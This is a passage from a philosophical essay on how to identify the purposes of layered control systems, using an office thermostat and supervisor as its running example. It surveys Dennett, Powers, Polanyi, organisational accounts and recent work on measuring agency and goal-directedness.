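This does not give goals to everything. Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the best place. These wants and beliefs add nothing, because we could predict without them that the lectern will stay put. The same applies to the marble in the bowl. Dennett counted a thermostat as a very simple case of something with goals, since we can predict when it will turn on the boiler without knowing whether it contains a metal strip or a microchip.

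Dennett and Pask can agree about the timer. Treating it as wanting a room at 21 degrees gives a wrong prediction as soon as someone opens a window, so by Dennett's standard, as by Pask's, it lacks that goal. They disagree only about a device that would behave exactly like the thermostat in every possible circumstance but work quite differently inside. Dennett would say that it has the same goal, whereas under Pask's requirement we can't tell until someone has examined the mechanism.

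Dennett expected that when the intentional stance works well for a complicated system, investigators will usually be able to interpret some of its internal states as representations. But he thought the successful predictions come first and justify the interpretation. Successful predictions are only evidence of a purpose in a machine, in Pask's strict sense, though they may be very good evidence.

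### Disturbing the quantity

Powers saw Rosenblueth and colleagues as holding a middle position in psychology between B. F. Skinner, who thought that external forces give a mechanism its apparent spontaneity, and Abraham Maslow, who wrote of higher "metamotivations". Powers himself contributed an experiment for finding purposes, which he called the test for the controlled variable.

The test addresses a difficulty that Cziko describes in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*. Any action has many effects, and watching doesn't reveal which of them matters to the one who acts. When a car's cruise control opens the throttle on a hill, it keeps the speed steady, with the side effects of burning more fuel, heating the engine and making more noise. A person who reaches for the salt and knocks wine into a companion's lap also produces two effects but intended only one.

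To carry out the test, an experimenter guesses which quantity the system is controlling and predicts how far a disturbance would move that quantity if nothing opposed it. The experimenter then applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance, and the quantity may be under control.

In a proportional loop of strength k, a disturbance moves the controlled quantity 1/(1 + k) as far as it would without the loop, or about 1 per cent as far for the thermostat in the earlier calculation.

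Cziko applies the test to Mr Smith, who is walking down the street. If he is out for exercise, he should refuse a lift, because he would then get none. If he is going to buy a newspaper, he should change direction when he hears that the corner shop has sold out but a machine the other way still has some. Asking him might be quicker, but he may hide his reasons or be unaware of them, and an experimenter can't ask an animal or a very young child.

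Similarly, an experimenter can separate two levels of Mr Smith's goals by satisfying the higher one in another way and seeing whether he still pursues the lower one. Suppose someone tells him the closing share prices. If he wanted the newspaper only to check them, he can now go home. If he carries on to the shop, he must have wanted the paper for something else as well.

A marble in a bowl resists a push without controlling anything, so Powers's full procedure requires more than resistance to a disturbance. The experimenter must also show that the system's own action opposes the disturbance, and then find how the system senses the quantity. Blocking that sense should destroy the control. For example, covering a thermostat's sensor with insulation will soon disrupt its control of the room temperature, whereas the marble has no sensor to block.

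These checks partly support both Dennett and Pask. An experimenter who disturbs a system can learn far more than one who only watches it. But to tell a feedback loop from a stable physical equilibrium, the experimenter also needs to know something about how the system is built, even if only where its sensors are.

### Marken's experiments on levels

The psychologist Richard Marken turned Powers's test into experiments with people at computers. A Cambridge University Press post about his book *The Study of Living Control Systems* describes such work as research into purpose, which means finding out which perceptions an organism controls.

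In one demonstration, several objects drift on a screen. Each object's position depends on the mouse, which moves them all, and on a separate disturbance that the computer varies slowly. A person chooses one object and tries to control it without saying which. Because all the objects move with the mouse, a spectator usually can't tell which one the person chose. But the computer can identify it by finding the object whose disturbance affects its position much less than it would if no one were controlling that object.

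If the person tries to hold the chosen object still, they have to move the mouse by an amount equal and opposite to that object's disturbance, and this movement also shifts every other object. The chosen object then hardly moves, but if the disturbances are independent and equally large, the variance of the other objects' positions (a measure of how much they move) is twice what it would be if the person left the mouse alone.

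This separates one goal from other possible goals at the same level. Marken and Powers looked for two levels in an experiment published in 1989 as "Levels of intention in behavior". People used a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a disturbance pushed the cursor around. Without warning, the computer reversed the handle's effect, so that a movement that used to send the cursor right sent it left.

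A simple control loop can't cope with this. Its corrections now increase the error, which causes larger corrections, and the cursor moves further and further from the target. People behaved this way for about half a second, then reversed their movements and regained control. Marken and Powers interpreted the half-second as the lower loop working as usual, and the recovery as the action of a slower, higher system that had perceived the changed relation between hand and cursor.

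The result is good evidence that two processes were at work, one faster than the other, but weaker evidence for a hierarchy in which one level sets the goal of the next. The cursor's target stayed the same, while the direction in which the person responded to an error changed. A single controller with a slow mechanism for adjusting itself could probably produce the same half-second of error, and the experiment doesn't show whether that mechanism should count as a level with a goal of its own.

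### Turning the question into a calculation

Computer scientists have more recently looked for definitions that could apply to any system, including a program whose inner workings are too complicated to read. *Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defined agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in different situations. A rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water in a pipe is not an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

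One formal test for purpose uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. Each variable, such as an action or an outcome, has a rule, called its mechanism, that determines its value. An experimenter changes the outcome's mechanism and checks whether the action's mechanism changes in response. If it does, the action may be a decision aimed at that outcome.

Kenton and colleagues also distinguished outcomes that matter for their own sake from those that matter only as means. To tell them apart, the experimenter cuts the outcome off from its further effects and repeats the check. Suppose a robot collects keys only because they open a door to some treasure. Once the keys no longer open the door, changing how easily the robot can collect them should not change its policy. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their procedure identifies which variables are decisions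 and which are the goals of those decisions. The main assumption in practice is that someone has chosen suitable variables and can carry out the experiments.

This method produces a diagram but doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) provides a measure that comes close to stating Dennett's idea mathematically. Called maximum entropy goal-directedness, it measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random.

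For a single choice among n actions, we can write the goal as a utility U, a number for how good each action is in each situation. The hypothesis is that the system tends to choose better actions, with probability

P(action) proportional to exp(β·U).

The number β measures how strongly the system favours better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score is the average of log P(action) over the system's actual behaviour, minus log(1/n), with β chosen to maximise the result.

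A thermostat that switches a boiler has two possible actions, on and off. Let U be 1 if the action moves the air towards the set temperature and 0 if it moves it away. A thermostat that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit per decision, the highest possible value. If it chooses wrongly a tenth of the time, it scores 0.53 bits. If it is wrong half the time, the goal doesn't help predict its actions, and it scores 0.

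In small experiments with simulated agents moving around a grid, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made the agent's behaviour more random or the goal easier to reach. If almost any path leads to the goal, knowing the goal barely helps us predict which path the agent will take.

Taylor's objection applies here in a new form. If any utility is allowed, we can give a clock a perfect score by choosing one that rewards whatever its hands do next. The measure therefore needs a restricted list of candidate goals, defined by outcomes rather than actions. The list makes the restriction explicit, which the 1943 definition did not, but someone still has to decide what goes on it.

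A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore used a different measure, defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out plans. They used smaller subtasks to measure each model's capabilities, then estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those capabilities fully.

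Most of the models fell short of that estimate. Their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder had only a moderate effect. These results are for models available in early 2025, and later ones may differ. More importantly here, the experimenters supply the goal in this test. A model fully directed at a different goal, perhaps one that training gave it unintentionally, would get a low score.

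David Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argued on philosophical grounds that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They considered four properties that earlier writers had thought essential to an agent: it is distinct from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adapts. They argued that whether a system has each property depends on a frame of reference, which includes where the observer draws the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adaptation. Their argument implies that two people could measure the same machine correctly and get different answers, though it doesn't imply that every frame is equally good.

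### Testing the heating system

The office heating system is convenient for trying these methods because we already know how it works. The table uses the proportional controllers from the earlier calculation, with k1 = 100 for the thermostat and k2 = 50 for the supervisor. The disturbances are also the same, a 10-degree cold front and a wall that makes the room feel 2 degrees colder. In the rows marked "frozen", the experimenter has stopped the supervisor from changing the thermostat's setting.

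| Disturbance | Supervisor | Change in air temperature | Change in felt temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold front | working | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Cold front | frozen | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Cold wall | working | +1.96 | −0.04 |
| Cold wall | frozen | 0 | −2.00 |

The cold front alone can't show the visitor which temperature the system controls. The system cancels almost all of the front's effect, so it is clearly controlling something, but the air temperature and the felt temperature change by the same amount.

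When the wall is cold and the supervisor is working, the felt temperature stays almost constant while the air becomes nearly 2 degrees warmer, although the wall has no direct effect on the air. Like the positions of the extra objects on Marken's screen, the air temperature changes more than expected because the system is using it to control something else. From this test alone, a visitor might conclude that nothing in the building has an air temperature as its goal.

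Freezing the supervisor shows that this would be a mistake. The thermostat then keeps the air temperature steady through the cold front and doesn't respond to the wall, so its own goal is an air temperature. The visitor might also find this out without touching the wiring. If the supervisor recalculates only every ten minutes, the air temperature will stay the same for up to ten minutes after the wall turns cold and then start to rise. As in the experiment with the reversed handle, the lower level is briefly visible because the two levels run at different speeds.

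The visitor's problem also applies to MacDermott's measure. For an on-off thermostat without a supervisor, "keep the air at 21" and "keep people comfortable" predict the same actions and get the same score on days when the air and felt temperatures agree. If cold walls make their predictions differ on half of the occasions, the hypothesis about air still scores 1 bit, while the hypothesis about comfort scores 0. The measure can distinguish the goals only if the record includes occasions when they conflict.

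Under Kenton's definition, the answer depends on where we draw the boundary, much as Abel and colleagues would expect. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat by itself fails to adapt its policy, because it keeps turning the cooler on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. The supervisor can only raise the setting, which makes the room colder still. But if we treat the two controllers as one system whose policy is the current rule for running the heater, the system does adapt when a cold wall changes how the air affects people. If we also include the engineer, who would rewire everything once she saw the cooler, the system adapts to both changes.

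All of these methods rely on somebody to suggest the right quantity. If the visitor doesn't think of felt temperature, they won't test for it, and will see only a thermostat whose target seems to wander. Even with good suggestions, some quantities are hard to separate.

Suppose the visitor interferes with the wire from the thermostat's sensor, so that the electrical signal no longer matches the temperature at the sensor. The thermostat will then keep the signal at the set value and let the temperature drift. Powers would expect this, since a loop controls what it senses. But the thermostat's behavior can't settle whether its goal is a temperature, which it sometimes gets wrong because its wiring is faulty, or only a certain voltage, which it never gets wrong.

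## Is a level's purpose defined from above or from below?

The office thermostat aims at 21 degrees because the supervisor set that figure. It aims at a temperature, rather than a humidity or noise level, because its maker gave it a temperature sensor. Writers on layered systems have tended to base a theory on one of these facts and treat the other as a detail. Some hold that a thing gets its purpose from the higher level that uses it or the larger system that contains it. Others hold that purposes begin in the processes that make up a system, and that its higher goals develop from those.

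### The case for above

In *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that every level of a machine or an organism leaves something open for the next level up to fix. He called whatever the higher level fixes "boundary conditions", a term he borrowed from physics. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, the laws of mechanics determined how a ball would roll at any given angle, but Galileo chose the angle.

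The laws of physics and chemistry don't determine the shape of a machine's parts or how they fit together. The designer chooses these so that the laws do something useful, which Polanyi called harnessing them. He described the result as dual control, because the machine obeys both the laws of its materials and the principles of its design. His longest example has five levels. A voice makes sounds, a vocabulary shapes the sounds into words, a grammar shapes the words into sentences, a style shapes the sentences, and a literary composition uses the style to convey ideas. Nobody could work out the vocabulary by studying the voice, or the content of the composition by studying its grammar.

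The heating system fits this pattern well. The physics of heat allows a room to have almost any temperature, the thermostat lets the supervisor set its dial, and the supervisor lets the manager set its rule about comfort.

Polanyi also saw that a boundary's importance can depend on what interests us. A saucepan is a boundary for the soup inside it, but the cook cares about the soup. A chess player's strategy is a boundary for the moves, and in that case we care about the strategy. Polanyi classed machines with the chess game, though he added that we can sometimes turn one kind of boundary into the other by shifting our attention. An engineer who uses the office to test a new boiler is interested in the boiler, so the whole building becomes a boundary like the saucepan. The supervisor still sets the thermostat that day, but the purpose is to give the boiler a steady load.

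Polanyi held that a complete physical and chemical description of a machine would not reveal what it is for. The philosopher Tihamér Margitay objected that industrial standards identify machines by their physical properties alone. Lowney, in *From Epistemology to Ontology to Epistemontology*, replies that such standards work only because the people who wrote them already knew what the machine was for when they chose which properties to list. This reply seems right about the purpose a machine serves for its users. It is less convincing about a purpose within the machine, such as a thermostat's reference value, which a technician can find without knowing what the owner wants.

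The American philosopher Robert Cummins made the case for defining purpose from above more exact in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He defined a part's function as what it contributes to an ability of the system that contains it. A function of this kind is called a role function. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulation carries food and oxygen around the body. The thermostat's role function is to switch the boiler according to the air temperature, because this helps explain how the heating system keeps a room comfortable.

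But the heating system can also run up a large fuel bill, and the thermostat contributes to that too. Cummins accepted that a part's function depends on which ability we want to explain. He thought such an explanation was interesting only if it accounted for a complicated ability in terms of simpler ones, which rules out some silly cases but gives no reason to choose comfort over the fuel bill. His definition also implies that a thermostat with a burnt-out switch has no role function, because it contributes nothing, although we would normally say that it is failing to perform one. Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining a part's function by its history of selection instead.

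In the 1980s the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied how operators deal with faults in industrial plants, arranged descriptions of a plant in a means-ends hierarchy of five levels. An operator looks one level up to find out why something is there and one level down to find out how it works, much as Cziko did with Mr Smith and his newspaper. The table applies Rasmussen's levels to the office.

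| Rasmussen's level | In the heating system |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep people comfortable within the budget |
| Abstract function | Balance the heat entering the room against the heat leaving it |
| Generalised function | Heating, circulation and control |
| Physical function | The boiler burns gas, the pump moves water, the thermostat switches the boiler |
| Physical form | Where the sensor hangs, how wide the pipes are |

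Every row describes the same equipment, unlike in a control hierarchy, where the thermostat would sit one row below the supervisor. Rasmussen noticed that the reasons for proper operation come from the top of his hierarchy and the causes of failure come from the bottom. For example, the pump should run because the room needs heat, but the room is cold because a bearing in the pump has seized. His scheme therefore supports the view that higher levels determine what the parts are for, but not that they determine what the parts manage to do.

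Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, gives a more physical account. *Upper-directed systems* (2012) sets out to explain why some things return to their course after an error and reach the same course from different starting points. He argues that all of them, from animals looking for food to thermostats and torpedoes, share one organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that contains it. Later work calls this larger structure a field. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a sunflower, whose head turns through the day, guided by sunlight. The chapter counts even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, though not as an agent. On this view, the marble in the bowl also has a goal of sorts.

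Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, trace the opposite view to Aristotle, who held that artefacts get their ends from the people who make them, while natural things have an inner source of change. They think biology was wrong to accept this division, because nobody can say what the inner source is. In their view only the artefact model is legitimate, provided that we count physical fields as well as human intentions as outside influences. A sunflower's ends would then come from outside it, as a hammer's do.

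In the office, the nearest thing to such a field is the air around the thermostat's sensor. The supervisor controls the thermostat but doesn't contain it, so it isn't a field in this sense. Containing the thermostat doesn't seem to be enough to determine its goal, because the thermostat responds differently to the same air when somebody turns its dial.

*Field goals*, a conference abstract on the theory, runs into the same difficulty with its example of a self-driving car that satellite signals guide to a waypoint. Two cars side by side receive practically the same signals, but they will drive to different places if their passengers have entered different addresses. Field theorists could reply that the stored address belongs to a further field inside the car. They do speak of nested fields, and *Agency as Internal Control* bases agency on hierarchies within a system. *Goal Directedness and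 the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) also presents fields as an addition to mechanistic explanations, not a replacement for them. But if the part of the field that determines the destination is inside the car, it is no longer clear that the goal comes from outside.

### The case for below

Organisational accounts start from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves. A bacterium that runs out of energy falls apart, while a car that runs out of fuel stays intact. In 2009 the philosophers Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed that a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that produces and maintains that part. For example, the heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body keeps the heart alive. They also required the organisation to have distinct parts that make different contributions, which excludes a candle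 flame even though it helps to keep itself burning.

This resembles Cummins's definition, except that no observer has to choose which ability matters. It also gives a standard for doing badly. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain that the liver, lungs and veins all rely on the heart to pump at a certain rate, so a heart that beats too slowly is failing by the standard of what the rest of the body needs. The standard can change with circumstances. For example, someone who has just held their breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster than usual.

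Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from organs to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition makes the next one easier. A single habit is more like a parasite than a self, but a large web of interdependent habits can survive only under certain conditions, and an action can help or harm the whole web. Goals connect particular movements to the web's survival.

Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite tall glass. The drink requires both the ale and the glass, but either can come from several places. The guest tries the refrigerator, the pantry and a shop, then finds the ale in a café. If one means fails, the guest tries another. If every means fails, the guest gives up that goal and looks for another way to serve the goal above it, which might be to feel at ease among friends. Maintaining the guest's whole web of habits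 comes above all of these goals. Barandiaran and Rama draw this as a hierarchy for simplicity, but think real goals are more tangled.

This is a case for defining purpose from below, in a sense closer to "from within", because the highest goal arises from the activity of the habits and not from a designer or user. It may look like another case for above because every other goal serves a higher one.

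Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to an error that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in one place, A, and the infant finds it there several times. The adult then hides it in another place, B, while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. The error is more likely after more successful searches at A, and less likely if the infant stands up for the search at B. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the habit of reaching towards A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. The results show that lower-level processes can prevent a higher-level goal from being achieved. It is harder to establish whether the habit has its own goal of repeating itself, since an engineer could describe it simply as momentum.

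The biologist Michael Levin, of Tufts University, argues that a whole's goals grow out of the abilities of its parts. A single cell regulates its own chemistry. When cells share electrical and chemical signals, they can pursue much larger goals together, such as building a face or a limb. Levin and his colleagues disrupted the faces of tadpoles so that eyes, jaws and other organs began in the wrong places. Many of these organs then moved to roughly normal positions without an outside controller, along paths that normal development does not follow.

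In other experiments, Levin's group briefly blocked electrical communication between a flatworm's cells, which caused a piece of the worm to grow a head at each end. When the group cut the two-headed worms weeks later, in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, though nobody had altered the worms' genes. Levin reads this as a change to the worm's target shape, comparable to turning the dial on a thermostat.

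These are good examples of capable parts, but they don't show that purpose is defined only from below. If the flatworm's tissue stores a target shape, many cells store it together, and it affects what each cell does. Levin says that higher levels change the options of the levels below. He thinks a higher level can specify a result and leave the details to the parts, because the parts are already good at solving smaller problems.

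### Who sets the conditions?

The philosopher Alicia Juarrero accepts Polanyi's description of how a higher level constrains a lower one, but objects to his account of where the constraints come from. In *Downward Causation* (2013), she points out that Polanyi thought no level could control its own boundary conditions, so some outside agency had to set them. That is true of a watch, but Juarrero thinks it is false of living things and even of some chemical reactions.

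Juarrero compares two cases. Heating a thin layer of water evenly from below eventually produces a pattern of rolling hexagonal cells, known as Bénard cells. The pattern then restricts how each molecule moves. Polanyi's account still holds here, because the edges of the pan and the source of heat are outside the water. In an autocatalytic reaction, by contrast, a substance helps to produce more of itself. In one step of her example, two units of a substance X combine with one unit of another substance and yield three units of X. Linked reactions of this kind can organise themselves into waves that alternate between red and blue. She argues that this loop of reactions creates the conditions that shape it. The higher level is only the lower-level processes operating under new constraints, and no outside agency imposes the pattern.

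Agler's *Emergence from Within and Without* defends Polanyi on organisms. Polanyi drew on experiments in which embryos repair and reorganise themselves, and in places he described new levels as arising by maturation, with no new agent entering from outside. Agler admits that Polanyi sometimes writes as if an external force were at work, and Juarrero quotes passages that support her reading, so Polanyi probably never fully settled the matter.

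Polanyi, Juarrero and Agler agree, however, that somebody outside a machine sets its boundary conditions. Juarrero's objection therefore does not affect Polanyi's account of the heating system, but it does show that the account cannot be extended to every layered system.

In *Physical Conditions for Primitive Functional Hierarchies*, the physicist Howard Pattee separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to confuse. He says that someone who looks down from the upper level takes the constraints for granted, asks how the system works, and finds that the parts obey the laws of the lower level. Someone who looks up from the lower level takes those laws for granted, asks how the constraints could have arisen, and finds that the laws don't clearly account for them. Pattee thinks both answers are correct. Similarly, we can agree that the supervisor sets the thermostat's goal today without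 agreeing on how the supervisor came to exist.

### Do organisational accounts apply to machines?

Pattee limits his discussion to collections that produce their own rules, and excludes machines because an external authority designed them. Barandiaran and Rama make a similar distinction, arguing that a designer or user typically assigns an artefact its goal. They accept that such a device may be goal-directed, but say it is not genuinely purposeful, because its continued existence does not depend on the result.

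They also list requirements for purposeful behaviour. The goal must shape the action from its start, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or change its method, and success or failure must affect what happens next. A washing machine stuck repeating the same cycle fails this test, and so does a robot that merely stops at the end of its instructions.

Engineers could build a heating system that appears to meet most of these conditions. If the boiler failed, the supervisor could switch to an electric heater, and if that failed too, it could keep one room warm and stop heating the others. Barandiaran and Rama would still say that the system was indifferent to its failures, because it does not maintain itself.

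Even here the line isn't perfectly sharp. Suppose the heating system has the task of keeping its own pipes from freezing. The pipes carry the hot water that protects them, so each helps to preserve the other, in a small loop of the kind that organisational accounts describe. But the system didn't make the pipes and can't replace one that bursts, and in mild weather it could stay switched off for months without harm. So it meets only a small part of the condition that Mossio and his colleagues set.

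It is also fair to ask why a goal should have to meet this condition. People on hunger strike pursue a goal that does not help to maintain their bodies. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that the strike maintains an identity, a web of habits and commitments. That is reasonable, but if identity is defined broadly enough, the answer would fit almost any goal. At most, organisational accounts show that a thermostat lacks the kind of purpose an organism has. It could still have a purpose in Pask's sense, which requires only that the mechanism represent a goal and pursue it.

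### Four changes to the heating system

The two cases are easier to compare if we change one thing at a time and ask what happens to the thermostat's purpose. Each change below starts from the original system.

Suppose the owner closes the office for the winter and replaces the comfort supervisor with one that keeps the pipes at 2 degrees. The pipes run through an outer wall, and their temperature is halfway between the room's and the street's. If it is −1 outside, the room has to be at 5 degrees, so the new supervisor sets the dial to 5. The thermostat's purpose for its owner has changed from comfort to keeping the pipes from freezing. Its role function has also changed, since it now contributes to a different ability of the system. The purpose in the thermostat itself has changed only in value, from keeping the air at 21 degrees to keeping it at 5.

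On a night when it is −17 degrees outside, the room must be at 21 to keep the pipes at 2, so the new supervisor sets the dial to 21, just as the old one did. The purpose for the thermostat is now entirely different, although the purpose in it has not changed. Inspecting the thermostat could not reveal which supervisor was in charge. This strongly supports the view that the reason for a level's goal is defined from above.

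The thermostat still limits what the new supervisor can do. When the street is at 3 degrees, a room at 1 degree would be warm enough for the pipes. But the dial goes no lower than 5, because the engineer designed it for seedlings, so the supervisor has to leave it at 5 and waste some fuel.

Suppose someone cuts the wire from the supervisor to the thermostat on a day when a cold wall has led the supervisor to set the thermostat to 22.72 degrees. The wall then warms up. By the earlier calculation, the supervisor would have lowered the setting and people would have felt a temperature of 20.59 degrees. Instead, the air stays at 22.55 degrees and people feel that temperature, which is nearly two degrees warmer.

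The purpose in the thermostat has not changed, because it has the same reference value and works towards it in the same way. The purpose for the thermostat is also the same, because the manager still wants it to keep people comfortable, although it now does this badly. But its role function has changed. The system has lost the ability to adjust to cold walls, so the thermostat no longer contributes to that ability, though it still helps to keep the room from freezing.

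Polanyi wrote that when a machine breaks down, the forces of nature are merely released from the restriction the machine had imposed. Cutting the wire doesn't release the thermostat in this way, because the last restriction is still stored in the thermostat's memory. The supervisor set the goal, but the goal doesn't depend on the supervisor to persist.

If the thermostat had no memory and only read the voltage on the wire, it would treat a cut wire as a setting of zero, and the heater would stay off. Whether a goal outlives the layer that set it therefore depends on the layer below. Levin suggests that some cancer cells have lost their electrical connection to the surrounding tissue and gone back to the smaller goals of a single cell. Unlike the thermostat with memory, which has only the last setting it received, a disconnected cell has older goals of its own to return to.

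**A sensor in the water.** A technician moves the thermostat's sensor from the air to the water in the radiators, and the supervisor is switched off with the dial at 21. Suppose the room would be at 5 degrees without heating, and that the radiators need water at 45 degrees to hold it at 21. If heat flows in proportion to differences in temperature, the air temperature p depends on the water temperature w as follows:

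p = 0.4w + 3.

The thermostat now holds the water at 21 degrees, and the room cools to 11.4. The purpose in the thermostat has changed from holding an air temperature to holding a water temperature, although no one has touched the dial. The purpose for the thermostat is the same as before, because the manager's wishes haven't changed. The device is now badly installed for what the manager wants, but nothing inside it is broken.

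If the technician switches the supervisor back on, it raises the setting because the room is too cold. If the dial went high enough, the supervisor would stop at about 45, and the occupants would feel no difference from the original system. The thermostat's goal can therefore be about a different quantity while the supervisor's goal, and even the occupants' comfort, stay the same. But this dial stops at 30 degrees, which brings the room only to 15, so the supervisor keeps its goal but cannot reach it.

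This is the clearest result in favour of a level's purpose being defined from below. The number 21 had no definite meaning until the sensor determined which quantity it referred to. The lower layer therefore determined what the goal was about, although a person had shaped that layer by moving the sensor.

Suppose the room would be at 5 degrees without heating, and the boiler can warm it by at most 20 degrees. The manager asks for 28. The supervisor passes this on, and the boiler runs without a break, but the air gets no warmer than 25.

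The thermostat's goal is still its reference value of 28 degrees, even though the air has settled at 25. It registers an error of three degrees for as long as the boiler runs, and if the weather improves, the air will rise to 28 and the boiler will begin to switch off. Barandiaran and Rama warn against treating whatever state a system settles into as its goal, since no system could then fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They make a similar point about a migrating bird, whose breeding ground still guides its flight even after climate change has made the place unfit for breeding.

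The level above has changed the purpose in the thermostat from holding 21 degrees to holding 28, and the boiler's weakness has not altered that purpose. The purpose for the thermostat now concerns orchids as well as people. The thermostat's role function is the most impaired, because a thermostat that never switches anything contributes no control.

An outside observer would have trouble discovering any of this, because settings of 26, 28 and 30 all produce the same behaviour while the boiler runs at full power. If a cold front lowers the unheated temperature by ten degrees, the air will also fall by ten degrees, as it would without a thermostat. Powers's test correctly shows that the system is not controlling the air temperature, but the system still has a goal for it.

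The boiler limits which temperatures the system can reach, while the dial limits which ones the thermostat can have as a goal. If the manager had asked for 35 degrees, the supervisor would have had 35 as its own goal but could not have passed on more than 30.

### A mixed answer

The four changes suggest that both sides are partly right. The level above fixes the wanted value and the reason for it. The level below fixes which quantity the value applies to, which values it can accept, and which of those it can reach. Polanyi's own theory allows for this, since Agler finds in it the claim that lower levels restrict what can happen at higher ones as well as leaving things open for them. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, also describes the lower entity as partly free and partly directed, and argues that goal-directed behaviour appears when these two influences are in balance.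 The supervisor would have nothing to do if nobody could turn the thermostat's dial, and a setting would be useless if the thermostat had no sensor.

The value can pass between levels without its reason, though, as the empty office on a very cold night showed. If "the thermostat's purpose" means the goal in its mechanism, both levels help to determine it. If the phrase means what the thermostat is for, only the people and layers above it determine that, and the lower level affects only how well the thermostat serves that purpose.

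How much of a goal each level defines also depends on how the levels communicate. The mixed answer fits hierarchies in which one level sends another a reference value. It fits less well where the higher level only selects a goal that the lower one already has, as in the hammering plan, or where the lower level must learn what its orders mean, as in feudal reinforcement learning. With written instructions, the higher level can specify which quantity to control as well as its value. The higher level can specify more of the goal when the lower level can understand more, but the result then depends more on how the lower level interprets its instructions.

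For the heating system, this settles what each layer's goal is and which facts would change it. Someone who thinks purpose is defined from above and someone who thinks it is defined from below should predict the same result for each of the four changes, and a technician could check the predictions in an afternoon. The remaining disagreement is about the reasons. Barandiaran and Rama could accept every result and still hold that none of these goals matters to the heating system itself. A follower of Polanyi could also accept them, but would still have to explain where the manager's reasons come from.

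## Does the chain of purposes reach a top?

Among people, the chain of reasons from the manager's wish for comfort to the owner's loan could go on for a long time, but inside the heating system it stops almost at once because the supervisor is the highest controller. This might seem to imply that the supervisor has no purpose, and therefore that the thermostat has none either.

### What the regress proves

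The argument goes as follows:

1. If anything in a layered machine sets a level's goal, it is the level above.
2. The machine has finitely many levels, so one of them is the highest.
3. No level in the machine is above the highest.
4. So nothing in the machine sets the goal of its highest level.

A stronger version of the first step is that every level gets its goal from the level above it. A finite machine has a top level with nothing above it, so this can't be true unless we count the people outside the machine as further levels.

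The conclusion is only about where the highest goal came from. The supervisor can have 21 degrees as its goal even though no part of the heating system chose the figure. To show that the machine has no purpose, the argument needs the extra premise that a level has a purpose only if a higher level in the same machine has one and passes it down. With this premise, the supervisor, as the top level, has no purpose, so it can't pass one to the thermostat. By the same reasoning, no level of a machine with a hundred levels would have a purpose.

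There is little reason to accept the extra premise. A purpose in a system, in Pask's strict sense, requires a mechanism that represents a goal and pursues it, wherever the goal came from. The thermostat with the cut wire kept working towards 22.72 degrees after it lost contact with the supervisor. The premise would also imply that no person has a purpose if human goals are in levels, because a human brain is finite too and one of its levels must be the highest. Anyone who made an exception for people would have to explain why no machine could qualify for it.

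A weaker premise is that a goal from outside the machine is not the machine's *own*. That may be true, but a level can have a goal that is not its own in this sense.

### Aristotle on final ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes how people's purposes form chains, as when bridle-making serves riding and riding serves the general's plans in war. He argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on forever, and "our desire would be empty and futile" (translation quoted in Coren, 2018, *Making Sense of the Sentence Nicomachean Ethics I.2.1094a18–22*). He seems to mean that each desire gets its point from the next, so if the chain never ended, no desire in it would have a point.

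Coren says this claim appears to be false, but finds it plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. It is less plausible as a claim about control. A thermostat can hold a room at 21 degrees even if the reasons for choosing 21 never end. An endless chain of reasons might make the heating pointless, but the thermostat would still be pursuing its goal.

Aristotle's passage has a second difficulty. He seems to move from the claim that our desires must stop somewhere to the claim that there is one end for the sake of which we want everything else. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, reports that the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, among others, accused him of a fallacy. If P(x, y) means that someone pursues x for the sake of y, the two claims are

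for every x there is some y such that P(x, y), and

there is some y such that for every x, P(x, y).

Even if every chain of purposes ends, the chains need not all end in the same purpose. In an office, for example, the chain that begins with the thermostat may end in the owner's wish to be free of debt, while the chain that begins with the fire alarm ends in the wish that nobody should die.

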